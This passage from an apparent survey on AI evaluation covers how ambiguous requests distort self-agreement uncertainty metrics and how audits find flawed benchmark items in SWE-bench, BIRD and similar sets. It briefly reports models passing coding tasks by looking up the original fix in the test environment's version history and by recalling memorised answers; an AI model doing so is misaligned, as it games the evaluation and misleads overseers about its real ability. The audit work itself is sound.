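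The average combines very different results for different models. Semantic entropy worked about as well as before for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and several other methods improved slightly. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that these models may know only one of the valid answers and keep repeating it, while larger models know several and alternate. If that is right, the metric, which is meant to detect ignorance, gets worse as models learn more. The GPT-4.1 figures are less certain than the rest, because the model made only 28 errors on the single-answer questions and 44 on those with several answers.

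A smaller test with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same pattern. For a method based on the average similarity of sampled answers, PRR fell from 0.690 to 0.269 with GPT-5.4 and from 0.623 to 0.180 with GPT-5.6. Counting the distinct meanings among GPT-5.6's answers gave a PRR of −0.029, no better than chance.

Asking a model for its own estimate did not solve the problem either. With GPT-4.1, this was by far the best method on single-answer questions, with a PRR of 0.855, but its PRR dropped to 0.295 when several answers were valid. That drop is harder to explain because the method doesn't use agreement.

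### Ambiguous questions can make a model look certain

When a question lacked essential information, the models usually chose one interpretation and answered. Gemma, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification, while Qwen asked on 0.7% of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 3.5%. Their answers were also fairly consistent, so the uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. When the researchers mixed ambiguous questions with single-answer ones, the PRR of semantic entropy was 0.444, again well below 0.589.

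The prompt probably contributed to the low clarification rates because it told the models to answer in one sentence and to provide only the answer. The study also counted every direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, so a confident answer lowered PRR regardless of its content. A grader that accepted answers under any reasonable reading would give different results, although it is hard to find a reasonable reading of "that region".

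The consistency doesn't depend on how anyone graded the answers. The varying data assistant does the opposite, spreading its answers to an ambiguous request over four lists. Ambiguity lowers self-agreement when a system divides its answers between readings and leaves it high when the system settles on one. An evaluator therefore can't tell from low agreement whether the model is ignorant or knows several good answers, and high agreement may reflect either knowledge or a habit of interpreting requests the same way.

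### Near-random performance under ambiguity

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse failure on questions with several true answers, such as "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" Methods that work well on single-answer questions did little better than chance on these.

The researchers wanted to compare each model's answers with a "true" distribution over the correct ones. To estimate it, they searched English Wikipedia for passages where the question's key words appear with each answer, and used another model to check that each passage states the fact. For the question about Frozen, they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, both existing datasets. Counts from a different large collection of text gave similar distributions.

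If p* is the estimated distribution and p is the model's, they define the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p*‖p) = Σ p*ᵢ log(p*ᵢ / pᵢ),

which is 0 when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. When a question has one correct answer, the formula reduces to −log of the probability the model gives to that answer. High entropy then guarantees a substantial error. If no answer has a probability above 0.5, for instance, the correct one doesn't either, and the error is at least log 2.

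The guarantee disappears when there are several correct answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any model distribution over K answers, one true distribution gives an error of 0 and another gives an error of at least log K. The error is 0 if the true distribution equals the model's. If all the true probability is instead on the answer to which the model gives the lowest probability, the model's probability for that answer is at most 1/K, so the error is at least log K. In the customer example, the varying assistant has an error of 0 if analysts choose readings in the same proportions as it does, and an error of 2.3 if D is the only acceptable reading. Its entropy is 1.22 in both cases, and no calculation that uses only the assistant's own answers can distinguish them.

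Tomov and colleagues tested three open models, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. They measured how often, out of two questions, the one with the larger error also had the higher uncertainty score. Chance is 0.5. Semantic entropy got between 0.73 and 0.91 on TriviaQA, where questions have one answer, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on the MAQA questions and 0.57 to 0.67 on the AmbigQA ones. Disagreement between three different models did even worse on MAQA, falling from at least 0.85 on TriviaQA to about 0.5. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many of the uncertainty scores tended to be higher when the error was smaller.

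These results are convincing for what they measure, but they don't measure correctness. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, yet its error is infinite because it gives Anna a probability of zero. A model that says "Elsa" 60% of the time, "Anna" 25% and a wrong name 15% has an error of 0.17. Someone who only wants to know which answers are wrong would prefer the first model.

For that purpose, *Why Don't You Know?* provides more relevant evidence and shows a smaller decline. It also reports the probability that a wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a correct one, for which chance is again 0.5. For semantic entropy, the average over the five models fell from 0.79 to 0.72 when several answers were valid, so the score became less informative about correctness but remained better than chance.

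### Humanity's First Exam

Repeatability still matters. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time can still fail most tasks with many steps. If the model is right 97% of the time at each step and errors are independent, a 23-step task fails more often than it succeeds.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark of 544 elementary prompts in 136 families of four. More than half of the prompts include an image. One task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and another is to count the coffee mugs without steam. Each family has a seed prompt and three variations. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variations change the wording,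 objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. A model passes a family only if it gets all 16 answers right, four for each prompt.

The researchers began with failures posted on social media and wrote new seed prompts for the same basic skills. Each seed had to test a single skill and produce at least one error when five models tried it four times each. Reviewers also checked that the task was easy to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, and that their average accuracy on one attempt was 90.8%.

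Kelly and colleagues left image generation out of their grading to concentrate on text outputs with objective answers. The expected answer to the neon sign prompt is "green; yellow; white; blue; blue". Requiring the semicolons is fair because the prompt asks for them.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single attempt, but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. All five had a family pass@4 of 100%. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap. Across 18 models, it ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

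The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts and passed 92.4% of the families. If its errors were spread evenly and independently, it would pass only about 70% of them (0.978¹⁶), so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. Those families may contain tasks that are hard for the model, or prompts where the expected answer is open to dispute.

Ambiguity could contribute to the gap, because a model that alternates between two reasonable readings would have a high pass@4 and a low pass^4. The screening removes many ambiguous prompts but not all. Suppose a quarter of people would read a prompt in a way that leads to a different answer. The chance that at least three of four raters still give the expected answer is 0.75⁴ + 4 × 0.75³ × 0.25, or about 74%, so the prompt would usually survive. A model that divided its answers in the same proportions would get all four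 attempts right 32% of the time. Requiring an error from the five test models also favours ambiguous prompts, because an answer based on a different reading looks the same as an error.

The prompt about coffee mugs asks about those "in the forefront", which has no sharp boundary. If one mug stood a little further back, two counts would be defensible. Most pictures here probably leave little doubt, though. Kelly and colleagues classify 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and Faisal lists misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects as the largest groups.

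Ambiguity seems unlikely to explain much of the 80-point gap, because the best model passes more than nine in ten of the same families. It could matter more among the leading models, where a few disputed families would be a sizeable part of the difference in scores. Evaluators could check this by showing people the rejected answers to the 112 public prompts and asking whether any are reasonable.

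### What self-agreement can measure fairly

Pairwise agreement is a fair measure of stability when the request allows only one reading and one answer. An evaluator could replace the manager's request with "List the five customers with the highest revenue in calendar year 2025." Suppose the assistant carries out any reading correctly 90% of the time and never makes the same mistake twice. Two of its answers to the rewritten request then agree with probability 0.9², or 0.81. On the original request, the choice of reading alone lowers this to 0.34 × 0.81, or about 0.28, because the assistant picks the same reading twice with probability 0.34.

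If the original wording must stay, the evaluator can compare verdicts instead of answers. A grader checks each attempt and accepts any valid answer, and pass^k then measures how often all k attempts are valid. If 90% of attempts are valid, pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, whether the assistant varies between readings or always uses the same one. The families in Humanity's First Exam work similarly, since different pictures can have different correct answers and the model only has to be right about each.

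Scoring a system by how often two verdicts agree would be a mistake, because an assistant that is right 90% of the time and one that is wrong 90% of the time both get 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The pass^k metric avoids this problem because it counts only accepted attempts.

Sometimes people want the same content every time. A manager who gets a different list of top customers every Monday has good reason to complain, even if each list is defensible. The company can instruct the assistant to interpret the request the same way each time, and measure how often it does so separately from whether its lists are correct.

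## Finding the affected items in a benchmark

When a grader rejects an output, the output or the grader may be wrong, and developers usually suspect the output first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a set of tasks in which coding agents rebuild old software. The researchers who built the tasks found 28 defects in the graders, 24 of which made correct work fail. They had initially blamed the model for 27 of the 28 defects.

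An evaluator can search for such defects by auditing the benchmark:

1. Sample items that strong systems fail, and some that they pass.
2. Have reviewers read each request and note which outputs they would accept, before they see the reference.
3. Show them the reference or the tests, and ask whether the grader would accept every reasonable correct output.
4. Label the cause of each problem.
5. Repair the item and grade the outputs again.
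6. Report how the scores and ranks change.

The published audits below each carry out some of these steps.

### Choosing which items to review

False negatives occur only among failed outputs, so auditors often start with the items that strong systems fail. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, which it had created in 2024 to avoid the flaws of the original SWE-bench. To select tasks for the new set, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the engineers flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept 500 tasks without major problems.

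In February 2026, OpenAI reexamined 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

That percentage is weak evidence about the whole benchmark. The 138 tasks make up 27.6% of it, and about 82 of them were flawed. If all the other tasks were sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be flawed. If half of the others were flawed, about 53% would be. The audit results can't be used to tell which case is closer to the truth because the audit didn't sample the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

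To estimate a benchmark-wide rate, reviewers need random samples of both groups. Suppose strong systems fail 100 of 500 items and pass 400. Reviewers check 50 from each group and find flaws in 30 of the failed items and 3 of the passed ones. The estimated rate is

0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.168,

or about 17%, whereas the failures alone would have suggested 60%.

Two later studies of SWE-bench Verified covered all 500 tasks. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, looked by hand for mismatches between the problem report and the developers' code change. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* used two language models to flag overspecified tests. Both found that the problems were concentrated in tasks that no system had solved:

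| | Tasks no system solved | Tasks most systems solved | All 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and He | 41.2% | 5.7% | 13.6% |
| *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* | 85% | 5% | 23% |

The totals differ partly because the two studies count different things. Wang, Xu and He include tasks where the developers' own fix was defective, and they call a report incomplete only if a project maintainer had asked for more information. Few reports meet that standard, but it requires less guesswork than asking a reviewer whether a report seems clear. Both totals are above the research institute Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate, given on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

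OpenAI's next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then investigated each of these several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their reviews identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Both percentages count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so the true share could be higher. OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for Verified.

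Models pass many of these broken tasks. The best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 are sound. The best model must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks, all of which an audit of failures alone would miss. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem the engineers named most often was that the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

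An item can also be ambiguous without affecting any current score, because every system happens to interpret it as the author did. It may still lower the score of a future system that interprets it in a different but reasonable way.

Reviewers with little time can start with items where several independently written solutions agree with each other but not with the reference. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* recommends investigating the benchmark in such cases. However, models can share a misconception, so their agreement doesn't prove that the reference is wrong.

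### Reading the request before the reference

A reference answer often looks like the obvious one to someone who has already seen it. A reviewer who knows that the reference ranks the "top five customers" by revenue may not notice that "top" could also refer to the number of orders. Reviewers can instead list every output they would accept before seeing the reference, then compare the two.

The SWE-bench Pro engineers saw the reference solution from the start, although they had to form their own opinion before using the automated analysis. It is unclear how much this matters. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* reports a test in which two model judges saw the reference fix for 138 tasks. Seeing it made the judges agree with each other more often (Cohen's kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.87), but did not measurably change their accuracy. People may be more prone to hindsight bias than these models, and hiding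 the reference for a few minutes takes little effort.

A checklist of specific questions helps reviewers find omissions they would otherwise fill in without noticing. Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, used one to correct about 2,500 training questions from BIRD. Their experts checked whether each question had a single interpretation and made clear what to return and whether to remove duplicates. They also checked the stored query, including how it handled ties and missing values. Each question went through two to four independent rounds of correction, and the experts found errors in 61% of the questions.

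Reviewers also need the background that a competent person would have. A bug report may not say which type of error a function should raise, but every similar function in the project may raise the same one. OpenAI therefore gave its investigating agents access to the code. Without it, they might have called a task underspecified when a developer could have settled the question by reading a neighbouring file.

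Next, reviewers check whether the grader would accept every output on their list. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified audit, the tests enforced details of the human solution. One of these was the task about type hints described earlier, from the pylint project. Its tests require the function name `get_annotation`.

Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. One such task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The description is of a function that misses one solution of a certain type of equation, but the developers' code change also fixed two other reported problems, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had miscellaneous problems.

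### Using models to find overspecified tests

Expert review is expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu tested whether language models could do part of it. Their judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read a task's description and tests but not the repository or, in the main experiment, the reference fix. The prompt describes competent developers who work on the project and have seen only the description, and asks whether every correct fix they might reasonably write would pass. Each judge answers on a four-point scale:

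| Score | What the tests require |
|---|---|
| 1 | Behaviour that the description states almost word for word |
| 2 | Also details that a careful reader would infer |
| 3 | One valid result among several, such as an exact error message |
| 4 | A particular way of writing the fix, such as a private function |

Aggarwal and Hu flag a task as overspecified when both judges give it a 3 or 4. One of their examples comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year, and the only change requested in the bug report is that it stop crashing. The test passes only if the field returns the exact text "0-0-0", so a fix that returns the date as entered, which the field already does with other invalid dates, would fail.

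Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on tasks whose tests were already known to be overspecified or sound. For overspecified tests, they used 112 tasks that OpenAI had excluded from Verified after all three annotators criticised the tests, and 75 SWE-bench Pro tasks that another team had repaired. For sound tests, they used 157 Verified tasks that the annotators had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved with differing code. They developed the prompt on 138 of these tasks and tested it on the other 206. The test set had 112 overspecified tasks, of which the judges flagged 100 (89%), and 94 sound ones, of which they flagged 4 (4%).

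GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have flagged 18% of the sound tasks. Using it together with Claude Opus 5.5 avoided many of these false alarms, though Claude Opus 5.5 alone did as well as the pair. The judges caught 97% of the tasks from OpenAI's annotation but only 78% of those from SWE-bench Pro. All these tasks are fairly clear cases, so the judges probably make more mistakes on borderline ones.

Across the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). On average, the top 30 Verified submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Difficulty explains only part of this gap. Among tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, the submissions solved an average of 41% of the flagged tasks and 93% of the others.

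### Regrading the rejected outputs

A low pass rate does not show that the failed fixes were correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore loosened the flagged tests and reran old patches (code changes) against them. They used 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions, covering 108 flagged tasks. Each patch had originally failed the tests for the new behaviour but had not broken anything else.

Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests. It received the description, the tests, the reference fix and the judges' explanations, but none of the submitted patches. The prompt allowed it to relax only what the description leaves open, and to decline if it thought the tests were fair. Aggarwal and Hu accepted a relaxed version only if it passed three checks:

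- at least one of the tests still failed on the original, unfixed code
- the reference fix still passed
- patches that had solved the task under the original tests still solved it

The model produced an acceptable version for 93 tasks and declined the other 15. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) then passed. One Django task is to make a web form display a maximum length of 255 again. The original test requires the program to store 255 as a number, but 22 of the 23 regraded patches stored it as text, which produces the same web page.

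Loosening any test will let more patches through, including wrong ones. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged and told the model to relax one requirement in each anyway. This let 120 of 417 patches pass (29%), and 96 of the 120 came from just five tasks. The researchers read a few of the patches for each of those five. In four of the tasks, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

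In a second comparison, the model received the same prompt for flagged and control tasks, did not see the judges' explanations, and was allowed to leave the tests unchanged. It changed no tests in the 79 control tasks. On the flagged tasks, it relaxed enough tests for 49% of the patches to pass. The comparison is not fully independent of the judging, because the same model had been one of the judges and may have repeated its earlier verdicts.

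If every patch that passed the relaxed tests counted as correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. Of the 30 submissions, 28 would change rank, by up to ten places, and the two that shared first place would drop to third and fourth. Aggarwal and Hu call these gains upper bounds. Subtracting the control's 29% from the 61% would roughly halve the gains, though five unusual tasks account for most of that 29%.

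The three checks catch a relaxed test that accepts the unfixed code, but they don't catch every test that is too loose. Another pylint task is to stop the program from storing data in a particular folder, and the report suggests `~/.local/share` instead. None of the top 30 submissions passed the original test, which requires a different folder, but all 30 passed the relaxed version. The relaxed version would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which the report gives no reason to use. A later section covers how to write tests that are neither too strict nor too loose.

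An auditor can also regrade patches without running any tests. Datacurve, a startup, drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reports that the benchmark's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Datacurve's summary rounds these to 25% and 8%. Because Datacurve chose the tasks at random rather than from known failures, these rates are evidence about the whole benchmark.

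VentureBeat adds 24% and 8.5% and concludes that about a third of all verdicts were wrong. This works only if both figures are shares of all attempts. If 24% is the share of correct patches that the tests rejected, and 8.5% is the share of wrong patches that they accepted, the overall error rate must be between 8.5% and 24%. The 900 attempts also provide less evidence than 900 independent ones would, because they cover only 30 tasks and attempts at the same task face the same tests.

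Datacurve published these figures to promote a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 1.1% and 0.3%. *Veritas* (2026) raises some doubt about the second number. Its auditors took the reference solutions of 106 DeepSWE tasks, removed one block of changes from each, and reran the tests. For 36 tasks, the shortened solution still got full marks. This suggests that many of the tests would miss an incomplete fix, though Datacurve's 0.3% could still be right if models rarely submit such patches.

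### Separating ambiguity from wrong references

A benchmark's error rate can combine very different problems. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used a model to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged a major problem in 25.7% of them and attributed each problem to the instructions, the software environment or the evaluation. In mathematics, where answers are usually easy to compare, 65% of the major problems came from the instructions. In safety benchmarks, which often rely on complex grading, the evaluation was the largest source of major problems.

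Such audits are now cheap. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) spent less than $15 auditing 50 bioinformatics tasks in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* But models also flag problems that do not exist. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues checked 56 of the major problems by hand, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The 25.7% is therefore probably somewhat too high, unless the model missed as many problems as it falsely flagged.

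For text-to-SQL, Jin and colleagues combined a model's reports with expert decisions. Their model ran its own queries on the database to test each stored query, at an average cost of $0.44 per question for BIRD. Two researchers then independently checked every item that the model had reported, and all four discussed any disagreements. They also searched for the same mistakes in other questions about the same database. They found problems in 263 of 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set, and in 76 of 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer and harder benchmark. They sorted the problems into four categories, and an item can belong to more than one:

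| Problem | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| E1: the query does not do what the question asks | 77 | 37 |
| E2: the query misunderstands the database | 152 | 44 |
| E3: the author had wrong domain knowledge | 28 | 9 |
| E4: the question or the output format is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |
| Any of the four | 263 | 76 |

The overall error rates are 52.8% and 62.8%, but ambiguity affects only about 15% of the questions in each benchmark. A typical ambiguous question (E4) asks for the "doctor's diagnosis" when two tables contain a column called "Diagnosis". In seven Spider questions, the stored query removes quotation marks from the results even though the question doesn't mention removing them, so a system that leaves them in fails.

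The other categories need a different repair. Some BIRD questions ask for values strictly between two numbers, but the stored query includes the two numbers themselves. Adding more references would not help because the existing one is wrong. Some items have both a wrong reference and an ambiguous question. One asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. Its query sorts the times as text, which can put them in the wrong order, and the question omits the year of the race and whether to return the driver's name or number.

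To see how much these problems matter, Jin and colleagues reviewed 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and reran 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The old and new rankings correlated at only 0.32.

Ambiguity can't fully explain this, because the researchers changed the stored query for 41 questions and the wording of only 19. When they corrected only the queries and left the questions and their accompanying notes unchanged, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected one, so the wording of the questions and notes seems to affect ranks as well. These correlations are rough, though, because they are based on only 16 systems and 100 questions.

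Jin and colleagues released two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. One repairs only the queries, and the other also clarifies the questions and notes. Evaluators can compare a system's scores on the two versions to measure how much unclear requests lower its score. A model that Zhu, Choi and colleagues trained scored only slightly lower on the first version (91.4%) than on the second (93.8%). However, they had trained it on corrected BIRD questions, so it may have learned which readings BIRD's annotators prefer, and the difference could be larger for a system without that training.

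### References that models remember

A model can pass an overspecified test by remembering the original fix. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company's reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1.

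OpenAI then checked for memorisation more broadly. GPT-5 received each task's description, fix and tests, and had 15 turns to get another model to reveal details of the task without revealing too much itself. All three models it questioned had memorised some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from a code change word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its fix from the task's ID alone.

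Memorisation inflates scores on clear tasks too, but success on overspecified tasks depends on it more. A capable programmer can solve a clear task without having seen the answer, but if a test requires an arbitrary function name, a programmer who hasn't seen the original code can only guess it. A higher score on overspecified tasks may therefore mean that a model has seen more of the benchmark, not that it writes better code.

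*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much memorisation affects scores by removing tasks that models appear to have seen. On medium-difficulty tasks, this lowered the solve rates of the ten best submissions by more than 20% of their original values. The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, so memorisation seems to explain less of the recent scores than of older ones.

Sometimes the benchmark itself contains the answer, so a model can pass without having memorized it. SWE-bench Pro's test environments contained each project's full version history, including the original fix. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the fix in more than 12% of the attempts that Datacurve reviewed. These lookups accounted for about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's.

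Auditors should examine successes on tasks that seem impossible. If a model passes a test that requires a name the task doesn't state, they can read its reasoning and check which files it opened. They can also ask it for the name without giving it the repository. If it still answers correctly, it has probably seen the fix before.

### Choosing a remedy

The easiest way to handle a flawed item is to delete it. When Wang, Xu and He removed the 68 mismatched tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 84 of 131 agents changed rank, mostly by one or two places, and the average pass rate rose by 2.8 points. But deletion removes many of the hardest tasks and doesn't settle whether the rejected fixes were correct. It can also inflate scores. If auditors examine failures more closely than successes, they will delete more failures, and every system's score will rise even if some of the deleted items were fine.

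Repairing the item usually preserves more information. If the reference is simply wrong, the evaluator should correct it first. If the request has several correct outputs, the choice of remedy depends on how many there are and how easily someone can recognise them:

| What the auditor finds | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The author had one meaning in mind, and the auditor can find out what it was | Rewrite the request | Add the two missing reports to the SymPy task |
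| There are a few valid answers | List them all | Accept both actors who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* |
| There are many valid outputs, but a program can check what makes them correct | Test the requirements | Check that the Django date field no longer crashes |
| There are many valid outputs, and no program can check them | Use people or models as judges | Assess a summary of a long report |

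It makes sense to try these in order, because a clear request with one answer takes the least work to grade. Renggli and colleagues give similar advice for database questions. They suggest changing the task or adding queries when the stored queries omit valid alternatives, and changing the task or removing the question when the database cannot answer it.

Rewriting is the wrong choice when the benchmark is supposed to measure how systems handle unclear requests. Specifying revenue and the calendar year makes the question about the top five customers easy to grade, but the question then no longer tests what a system does when a manager leaves those details out. An evaluator who wants to measure that should keep the original wording and accept all four lists, or give credit for asking the manager what they meant.

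Some items allow more than one repair. For the pylint task, the evaluator could add the name `get_annotation` to the description, which takes a minute and makes the existing tests fair. The evaluator could instead write new tests that check whether the finished diagram shows the right types, whatever the function is called. This takes more work, but it leaves the programmer free to choose a design, as the original bug report did.

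## Making the request specific or letting the system ask

The simplest way to fix an ambiguous request is to rewrite it so that it has only one reading. If several readings matter, the evaluator can write a separate request for each. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the ambiguous wording and let the system ask what the user meant.

### One question for each reading

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael et al., 2020) introduced the practice of pairing each reading of a question with its own rewritten question and answer. Its questions come from NQ-Open, a benchmark of real Google searches built on the assumption that each question has one correct answer. For example, the first Harry Potter film premiered at the Odeon Leicester Square in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November, so the dataset has two versions of the question "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" One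 adds the name of the theatre, and the other adds "in cinemas". Each version changes the original wording only as much as needed to make one answer right and the others wrong.

Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions. For each development and test question, two people searched independently and a third checked their work. They found more than one answer for over half of these questions. Only one person searched for answers to each training question, with no check, and 47% of those questions had more than one answer. Min and colleagues think the people working alone missed some answers, so the measured share depends partly on how hard people look.

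It probably also includes readings that nobody had in mind. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, 2026) point out that the readings reflect what annotators found on Wikipedia, not what the searchers meant. For "What is the dog called in Midsomer Murders?", one rewritten version is about the dog's breed.

Even so, unmarked ambiguity seems to lower scores on NQ-Open. Min and colleagues read 50 of their best system's outputs and found that it was right on 13 of the 20 questions with one answer (65%), while the best systems scored about 42% on NQ-Open as a whole. Twenty questions are too few for a precise estimate.

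Splitting a question also changes its weight in the total score. If an evaluator replaces "our top five customers last year" with four specific requests, the original request counts four times, and a reading that one analyst in ten would choose counts as much as one that half would choose. Weighting each item by the share of analysts who would choose that reading (0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1) fixes both problems, but most benchmarks don't have these figures.

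### Writing out every reading of a database question

*AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) applied the idea to database queries. The benchmark has 1,277 ambiguous questions and 2,965 rewritten versions, each with its own SQL query. In the question about "screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract", the contract may apply to both groups or only to the editors. A language model generated the 846 databases so that each question would stay ambiguous even to someone who could see the data.

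Saparina and Lapata told the models that a question might be ambiguous and asked for a query for each reading. The best model, Llama 3 70B, produced 31% of the correct queries for ambiguous questions, compared with about 65% for questions rewritten to have one reading. It found all the readings of a question less than 2% of the time. Most of the drop comes from answering only one reading. The ambiguous questions have 2.3 readings on average, so a model that got 64.5% of single readings right but gave only one query per question would find 0.645/2.3, or 28%, of the queries.

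AMBROSIA's databases have only three to five rows per table, and each question has only one ambiguous phrase. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses six large, unmodified databases from BIRD and Spider 2.0. GPT-4.1 proposed 180 questions for each database, and the researchers chose 101 that were realistic and ambiguous. They listed the ambiguous phrases in each question, the possible meanings of each phrase, and a query for every combination of meanings.

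A few ambiguities in one request can produce many readings. One question asks for "the total revenue for each nation in 1995". Revenue may be before or after discounts and may include or exclude returned items. The nation may be the customer's or the supplier's, and the year may refer to any of four dates, including the order date and the date of receipt. Together, these choices give 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 readings.

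The work took about 2.5 hours per question, or roughly 250 hours. Hu and colleagues did it themselves because it required expertise in both linguistics and databases. In a second round, they found errors in over 60% of the questions, such as missing phrases, missing meanings or overly vague wording. A final check found errors in fewer than 2%. The same people wrote the guidelines and did the checking, so the 2% measures how closely the annotations follow the guidelines, not whether they contain every reasonable reading.

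The guidelines also remove some ambiguity in advance. Systems receive a list of conventions for the whole benchmark, such as returning all tied rows and not rounding numbers. This takes little effort and settles choices that would otherwise affect nearly every question, including the ways of handling ties that Xu and colleagues found in BIRD. The guidelines exclude expressions such as "last year" because their meaning changes over time, so they would have ruled out the manager's request for the top five customers.

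### What rewriting hides

Hu and colleagues turned the 101 questions into 311 tasks by repeatedly picking a meaning at random for each ambiguous phrase. A language model simulates a user who knows the chosen meanings. The system can ask this user questions before it submits a query, and the query counts as correct if it returns what the user wanted. Extra columns are allowed, so a system that shows revenue both before and after discounts can succeed without asking.

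Hu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the task separately, checking whether each model could list the ambiguous phrases and their meanings, and whether it could write the query when given the intended meanings.

| Model | Lists every annotated ambiguity | Lists exactly those | Correct query, meanings given | Correct query, must find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.2% | 0% | 67.5% | 57.9% |
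| GPT-6 Sol | 40.8% | 9.3% | 74.6% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5% | 7.4% | 56.3% | 29.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.7% | 1.6% | 52.1% | 26.1% |

GPT-6 Sol beats GPT-5 by seven points when it is given the meanings but trails by six when it has to find them out. A benchmark of rewritten questions would show only the first result. The six-point gap is uncertain because tasks made from the same question are not independent. For scores near 50%, the standard error would be 2.8 points with 311 independent tasks and 5 points with 101, and the true standard error is probably between the two.

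GPT-5 leads, but whenever it found all the annotated ambiguities, it also listed others, which the last column doesn't show. Some of these additions may be reasonable readings that the annotators missed, but Hu and colleagues found that models often question clear phrases. A user would have to deal with all the additions.

### Asking about incomplete bug reports

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested what coding systems gain by asking questions. GPT-4o rewrote the 500 reports in SWE-bench Verified as summaries that convey the general problem but omit the details needed to solve it. Each model worked under three conditions: with the full report, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a simulated user who had the full report.

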